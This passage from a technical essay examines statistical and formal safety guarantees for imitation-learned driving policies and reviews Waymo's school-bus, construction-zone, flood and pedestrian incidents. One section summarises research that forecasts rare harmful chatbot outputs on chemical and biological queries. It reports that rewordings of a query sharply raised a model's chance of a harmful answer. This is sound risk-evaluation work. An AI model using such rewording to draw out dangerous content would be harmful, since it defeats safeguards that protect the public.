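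The certified set can be narrow. Suppose one driver spends 2 seconds per trip close to cyclists and 10 seconds above the speed limit, and another spends 6 seconds close to cyclists and never speeds. A policy with 4 seconds close to cyclists and 5 above the limit is in the hull, but a policy with 2 and 0 is outside it, even though it looks better on both measures. It is excluded because the method includes no assumption that less of a feature is safer.

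Lindner and colleagues also prove that inferring a reward can fail here even with a perfect demonstration. Suppose a rule allows a shuttle to use the bus lane on at most half its trips, and the best policy uses it on exactly half, at random. Any reward that makes this policy optimal must be the same for both lanes. Using the bus lane on every trip is then also optimal under that reward, even though it breaks the rule.

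The convex hull method also worked when the environment changed. In one set of grid worlds, a fifth of the moves were random during the demonstrations, but none were during the test. Policies copied from the demonstrators broke the limits in the test, while those from the convex hull did not. The method also remained safe at a simulated junction when aggressive drivers replaced the defensive ones from the demonstrations. It needs a simulator or a model of the new environment to recalculate the policy's feature counts there.

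Estimated counts weaken the guarantee. With $k$ features, $m$ caps and $K$ demonstrators, the number of runs required from each demonstrator is more than

$$\frac{k\ln(mK/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)}$$

to ensure, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that no cost exceeds its cap by more than $\varepsilon$. For 15 features, three caps, ten demonstrators, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 4,800 runs for $\varepsilon = 1$ and 48 million for $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

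This method fails if a feature is missing, as does any bound based on feature counts. It also fails if a demonstrator only appears to be safe. If one of the ten drivers would not notice a pedestrian stepping out, that driver's clean recordings look just like the others'. The assumption is about what the driver would do in that encounter, and such recordings can't confirm it.

### New cases drawn like the old ones

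Some guarantees require only that new cases come from the same source as the recorded ones, with no assumptions about physics or features. Conformal prediction uses a weak form of this requirement called exchangeability, which means every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely.

Suppose that after training, the company records 1,000 fresh trips by the driver. For each trip it calculates the largest gap between the braking the policy would have chosen and the braking the driver actually used. If another trip is exchangeable with these, its gap is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001. The chance that it exceeds the $k$-th smallest recorded gap is therefore at most $1 - k/1{,}001$. To guarantee an error rate of at most $\alpha$ from $N$ trips, the company uses the gap with rank

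$$k = \big\lceil (1-\alpha)(N+1)\big\rceil.$$

For $\alpha = 0.001$, this is the largest of the 1,000 gaps. For $\alpha = 0.0001$, it would be the 1,001st, which doesn't exist, so the method can't certify an error rate below about $1/N$.

The guarantee also holds only on average over new trips. With $\alpha = 0.001$, it allows a policy that never brakes for pedestrians, because that policy has a large gap on only one trip in 10,000. The guarantee applies to the driver's trips, so exchangeability no longer holds if the policy's own driving leads to different states.

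Seo and colleagues use conformal prediction to set the level of disagreement between networks above which a situation counts as unfamiliar. With a stated probability, at least a chosen share of the steps in a new run stay below this threshold. This guarantee applies only if the run comes from the same source as the training data, so it limits false alarms in familiar situations but does not bound how many unfamiliar dangers the filter misses.

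In a car simulation where none of the 1,000 training runs entered the dangerous area, the calibrated filter still recognised 95% of unsafe states. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced this to 43%. The conformal guarantee does not imply the 95% figure, which is an experimental result.

PAC-Bayes bounds allow the company to train a policy and certify it on the same cases. Before seeing the cases, the company fixes a probability distribution $P$ over policies. Training produces another distribution, $Q$, and the shuttle draws a policy from $Q$ for each trip. If none of these policies fails in any of the $N$ cases, a standard version of the bound states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the failure rate on new cases is at most

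$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{N}\right).$$

The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far training moved the distribution. For $N = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is about 0.007 if training changed nothing and about 0.056 if the divergence is 50. Both limits are higher than the 0.003 that the rule of three gives for a fixed policy with no observed failures. The company also needs a way to test each policy on each case, which usually requires a simulator because a recording of the driver shows only what followed the driver's actions.

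### Extrapolating from near misses

A record of whether each of $N$ cases failed gives little information about failures much rarer than $1/N$. Measuring how close each case came to failure gives more, provided that rare cases follow the same pattern as less rare ones. Extreme value theory describes the patterns that the largest values in a sample tend to follow.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use it to predict harmful outputs from chatbots. A chatbot's answer to the same query can vary, so each query has some probability $p$ of producing a harmful answer, even if it has never done so in testing. Jones and colleagues estimate $p$ for a small set of queries and convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. They assume that among the highest scores, the share of queries $S(\psi)$ that score above $\psi$ satisfies

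$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer queries, so $-\ln p$ shrinks by the same factor for every tenfold increase in the number of queries. For example, suppose one query in 100 has a $p$ of at least 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has a $p$ of at least 0.001. Then $-\ln p$ falls from 9.21 to 6.91, which is three quarters of its earlier value. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 3.89, so one query in 100,000 should have a $p$ of at least about 0.02.

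Jones and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 queries they generated for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small subsets of the queries to predict the highest $p$ in much larger ones. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest $p$ among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and 34% underestimated the risk. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, underestimated it 72% of the time. In most of these tests, $p$ was the probability of one particular harmful text or keyword, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer.

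This is good accuracy for a forecast a hundred times beyond the data, but an error of a factor of ten is large when safety is at stake. A forecast of ten catastrophes would be consistent with anything from one to a hundred, and about one forecast in seven would be off by more than that. The method gives an estimate but does not bound the probability that the estimate is wrong.

It also requires the test queries and the later ones to come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when they don't. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that for one query, the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings raised a model's probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 0.19. The two versions mean almost the same thing, so the assumption that risk varies smoothly between similar queries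 may also fail.

Angell and colleagues pooled 7,725 reworded queries and used a random 30% to reliably predict the worst risk among the remaining, unseen queries. But a random split puts versions of the same question in both groups, so the test does not show how well the forecast would work for questions on new subjects.

The shuttle company could apply the same idea to how far the learned policy strays from the centre of its lane in trial runs. Suppose it strays by more than 0.5 metres on 10% of trips and by more than 0.7 metres on 1%. If every further 0.2 metres is ten times rarer, the shuttle reaches the drop, 2 metres from the centre, on about three trips in a billion. But a power law fits the same two measurements and gives about eight trips in a million, roughly 2,400 times as many. More data on moderate deviations would help to distinguish the two curves, although they could still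 diverge at larger deviations.

Both forecasts fail if falls have a different cause from ordinary drift. For example, if a tyre bursts on one trip in 50,000 and the shuttle swerves straight over the edge, the small deviations in a thousand normal trips contain no information about such falls.

### The assumptions compared

| Assumption | What it lets the company certify | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
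| Harm changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance | Limited harm close to recorded states | A sudden jump in harm, as at the edge of the drop |
| Known dynamics, bounded disturbances and a complete list of forbidden states | No entry into a listed state from the certified region, even in unrecorded situations | An unlisted danger, or a disturbance beyond the stated limits, such as a pedestrian who steps out closer than expected |
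| A valid bound on the model's error, and data that cover the expert's behaviour | Expected return close to the demonstrator's | A confident but wrong model; rare encounters that barely affect the average |
| Safe demonstrators, and costs that are linear in known features | Every expected cost stays below its cap | A missing feature, or a demonstrator whose unsafe habit never showed in the recordings |
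| New cases come from the same source as the old ones | An average failure rate down to about $1/N$ | Changed conditions; any hazard much rarer than $1/N$ |
| Rare cases continue the pattern of near misses | An estimate, without a guarantee, of rates well below $1/N$ | A rare failure with a different cause, such as a burst tyre |

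## Rare situations in automated driving: what developers do and what has gone wrong

Developers of self-driving cars have far more recorded driving than the shuttle company, but their vehicles still get into unusual situations and handle some of them badly. In the United States, a company that recalls such vehicles must file a public report on the defect and the fix, so we can compare the theory with some real failures.

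### Two experiments with recorded driving

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a driving policy at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. They found that plain behaviour cloning could not handle complex situations even with 30 million examples. The policy's task was already relatively easy, because a separate perception system turned the sensor readings into a simplified picture of the road and a controller turned the planned path into steering and braking.

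They then altered some of the recordings by moving the car off its recorded path partway through a stretch of driving and computing a smooth path back to the driver's route. This gave the policy examples of recovery, as ALVINN's shifted images had. But some of the altered paths ran into other vehicles or off the road, so the engineers added penalties to the imitation loss. One penalty grew as the car's planned position overlapped more with another object, and another applied when the car left the road. They tested what each change contributed by removing it, and the complete model later drove a real car.

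An engineer could add a penalty for leaving the road, which would discourage the shuttle's policy from driving over the drop, even though no driver has ever done so. The policy would learn where the penalty applies from the altered paths. Like DART's steering noise, this method helps little with the pedestrian case.

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), also by Waymo researchers, combined imitation with reinforcement learning. The policy learned from over 100,000 miles of urban driving and practised in simulation with a simple reward that penalised collisions and leaving the road. The researchers grouped their test scenarios by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in easy scenarios that the demonstrations covered thoroughly, but the combined method had over 38% fewer failures than imitation alone in the hardest scenarios.

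Grouping the results this way matters because an overall average can hide most of the improvement. Suppose 1% of scenarios are hard, and a cloned policy fails in 10% of those and 0.5% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is 0.595%. Cutting failures in the hard scenarios by 38% lowers the overall rate only to 0.557%. However, grouping the results requires hard scenarios to test on, and 62% of the failures in those scenarios remain after the reduction.

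### Finding rare events and making them up

Developers with a large fleet can search its recordings for unusual events. Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about two million a week, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. At that pace, the fleet would encounter an event that occurs once in ten million miles about ten times a year, but would have only about a 10% chance in a year of encountering one that occurs once in a billion miles.

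Searching also requires some idea of what to look for. Hard braking is easy to find in a log, but a car that drives smoothly into a closed lane may leave no obvious trace. The fleet must also encounter an event before anyone can find it in the logs, so that data can't help with the first encounter.

Simulation avoids this delay, because engineers can add a pedestrian to any recorded trip. Theocharous and colleagues, for example, recently created synthetic near-collisions by altering ordinary recordings. A simulator can represent any hazard its designers thought of, including some that no vehicle has met. But the designers also have to decide what happens next. If they assume pedestrians always jump back, a policy that never brakes will pass every test with a pedestrian.

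A learned simulator generates scenes with a network trained on recordings and can produce combinations that nobody wrote down. But its predictions are least reliable for events missing from its training data, as in Seo and colleagues' experiment with the forbidden area.

Stress testing searches a simulator for failures. A program varies the pedestrian's timing, distance and speed, and keeps the variations that bring the shuttle closest to a collision. This finds failures much faster than random trials. It may also find collisions that no driver could avoid, such as one with a pedestrian who appears one metre ahead, so engineers need to separate those from faults in the policy.

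A collision found this way has no natural frequency, because the program chose the situation. If engineers instead draw situations at random from a known distribution $q$, they can correct for having made the dangerous ones too common. Let $p(x)$ be the real probability of situation $x$. After $n$ simulated trips, the estimated collision rate is

$$\hat P = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{collision in trip } i],$$

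where $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if there is a collision and 0 otherwise. Suppose a pedestrian steps out on every simulated trip, and the shuttle hits 200 pedestrians in 10,000 trips. The real rate of encounters is one in 10,000, so the ratio $p/q$ is 0.0001 and the estimate is two collisions per million trips. Simulating pedestrians at their real rate would take about 100 million trips to produce the same 200 collisions.

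This is a large saving, but it depends on knowing $p$, which the company has to estimate from real roads. The correction also fails for any situation the simulator never generates. If real pedestrians sometimes step out at 4 metres and simulated ones never appear closer than 6, then $q$ is zero for encounters closer than 6 metres, and running more simulated trips will not produce one.

Some developers also provide remote assistance during the trip. When a car's software is uncertain how to handle a situation, it sends a question to a person elsewhere, who can see the car's camera feeds and advise it. This can help with hazards missing from both the recordings and the simulator, if the car stops, sends the right question and gets a correct answer. In one of Waymo's school bus incidents, the car did stop and send a question.

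### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing red lights or extending its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In late 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for such buses but then drove on too early. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that change, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as blocking the bus, and the car moved off to get out of the way.

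Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in the rate at which cars passed buses. They updated 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to this behaviour.

The cause Waymo gave was a change in prediction, not a lack of demonstrations. The feature that moved cars out of the way existed before the August release, but the behaviour appeared only after that release. The more than 100 million miles driven under earlier software therefore provided no evidence of a problem that the new release introduced.

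Incidents continued after the update. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. There was no crash.

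Guarantees for learners with a mentor exclude this kind of failure by assumption. The car was uncertain, stopped and asked in time, but the answer was wrong. Five other vehicles passed the same bus while it was stopped, so copying what most drivers did there wouldn't have been safe either.

In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the 2025 update had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin school district had recorded 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta had recorded six. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). This is weaker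 evidence that the update worked than an absence of violations would be, because a violation leads to a citation only if someone sees and reports it.

Nobody outside Waymo knows how many stopped school buses were in its training data. The company met with the Austin school district in December 2025 to discuss collecting data on different light patterns and conditions, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). The meeting suggests that more data seemed useful, but it doesn't establish that missing data caused the violations.

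### Closed lanes and flooded roads

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone on a freeway in Phoenix, and on 19 April five more did the same. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the defect to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

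The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. New software recognized construction zones better, gave them a higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made more remote assistance available. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June, and every affected vehicle had the update by 29 June.

The problem then returned. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic on a freeway, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Starting 11 November, California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state's motor vehicle department cited repeated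 entries into construction zones despite corrective measures.

Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from these closed-lane incidents and was still working on a fix when it announced the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The first recall report doesn't describe the training data, so it is unclear whether the cars weighed the hazards badly because the data had too few examples of closed lanes or for some other reason.

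The 13 entries in spring fell on only three days, with five on one day and seven on another. Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same kind of closure until someone intervenes. Errors across a fleet of 4,000 cars are therefore correlated, and a bound that treats every trip as an independent trial may be much too tight. In the worst case, seven cars at one closure provide little more information than one.

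Waymo's flood recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covered 3,791 vehicles. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross. It slowed down but kept going, so a better detector alone wouldn't have fixed the problem. The car also needed a better response to the water. Here too, the training data are not public.

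Waymo's first response, on the day of the incident, was to restrict driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads, using weather controls and map changes. It was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the report in May. In the bound $mL$, $m$ is the probability of an unrecorded situation and $L$ is the largest loss. The restriction lowers $m$ without assuming anything about how the car behaves in water, but its effectiveness depends on how well Waymo can predict where floods will occur.

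Avoiding a problem is easier than stopping safely once it has begun. Claims Journal also reports that during a large power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked other vehicles. A car stopped in a junction can block an ambulance, so stopping is not always the safe option that Liaw and Plaut's guarantee requires.

### A child behind a parked car

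On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries, according to NHTSA, which opened an investigation. According to NTSB findings reported in the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*, the car was travelling at 17 mph when it braked and struck the child. A remote agent called the emergency services afterwards, but there had been no time for the car to get remote guidance before the collision.

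This case resembles the shuttle and its pedestrian, but it doesn't show that the car lacked examples of children running into the road, since the car did brake. Stopping from 17 mph (about 27 km/h) takes about 6.3 metres with the brakes and 0.2-second delay assumed for the shuttle in the reachability example. If a child appears closer than that, even a perfect response comes too late. The remaining choice is how fast to pass the parked cars before a child appears.

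Demonstrations could mislead a learned policy about that choice. A careful driver might slow to 10 mph beside double-parked cars at a school, while most drivers pass them at 20 without hitting anyone. Recordings of those trips would make 20 mph look safe. The available findings do not establish what Waymo's software learned about speed near schools, or whether a slower approach would have prevented this collision.

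### How ISO 21448 treats unknown scenarios

None of these failures required a broken part. A separate international standard, ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases. Its subject is the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns harm that arises because a working system can't cope with a situation or because someone misuses it in a foreseeable way. Its companion, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems.

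ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. For a known hazardous scenario, the developer identifies what triggers the harm, then improves the system or restricts where it may operate. The developer can then test that scenario to see whether the change worked.

Developers have to search for unknown hazardous scenarios, since nobody can write a test for a situation they haven't thought of. They can drive on varied roads, randomise simulations, and study incidents after release. Each discovery moves a scenario into the known group. Before release, the developer must also argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low, using criteria chosen in advance. The standard does not require proof that no unknown hazardous scenarios remain, which no amount of testing could provide.

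Statistically, this search estimates the missing mass. If a developer drives 200,000 representative miles and finds no new hazardous scenario, then by the rule of three, new ones turn up less than 1.5 times per 100,000 miles, at 95% confidence. As with the shuttle's recordings, this puts an upper bound on how often they occur but not on how much harm they do.

Waymo's recalls also show that the first fix for a known hazard may not work. Freeway construction zones were known to be hazardous for its cars by April 2026, yet cars were still entering closed lanes in November. A software change alone can also make a scenario hazardous. The August 2025 release made cars more likely to pass stopped school buses, so a developer may have to repeat old tests after each change.

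### What the crash record can show

Waymo's overall record is nevertheless very good. By the figures given earlier, its cars had about three crashes with a death or serious injury, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. This agrees with the company's claim of 95% fewer serious crashes, which Rivers also cites. In December 2025 Waymo said that its cars had one twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians as human drivers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

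Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference in serious crashes. If such crashes occur independently, a count of three is consistent at 95% confidence with a long-run average of up to about 8.8 crashes over the same distance, which would still be 85% below the human figure of 58. This calculation treats 58 as exact, but it is an estimate that depends on how well Waymo matched the streets.

Death rates alone are much harder to assess. By RAND's method, it would take about 2.75 billion miles without a death to show that driverless cars have a tenth of the human death rate. Waymo drove about 170 million miles between July 2025 and June 2026, so at that pace it would need about 16 years. A larger fleet would cover that distance sooner, but its software would still change many times before it finished.

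An average this good can also coexist with a fatal flaw. Suppose some rare situation occurs once in a billion miles and the car's response always kills someone. The chance of no such death in Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles is

$$e^{-0.2713} \approx 0.76.$$

The record would therefore probably contain no sign of the flaw. The flaw would add only 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles, less than a tenth of the human rate in RAND's report, so the fleet could still be much safer than human drivers overall. But in a fleet driving a billion miles a year, the flaw would cause one death a year on average.

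Near misses can reveal some flaws earlier. None of the 11 closed-lane incidents in autumn 2026 caused a collision, so they did not add to the crash figures, but they were enough for California to act. The lack of injuries was weak evidence that workers behind the cones were safe. If the incidents are treated as independent trials, 11 entries without a collision are consistent with a collision risk of up to 24% per entry. The true limit is probably higher, because several happened on the same day.
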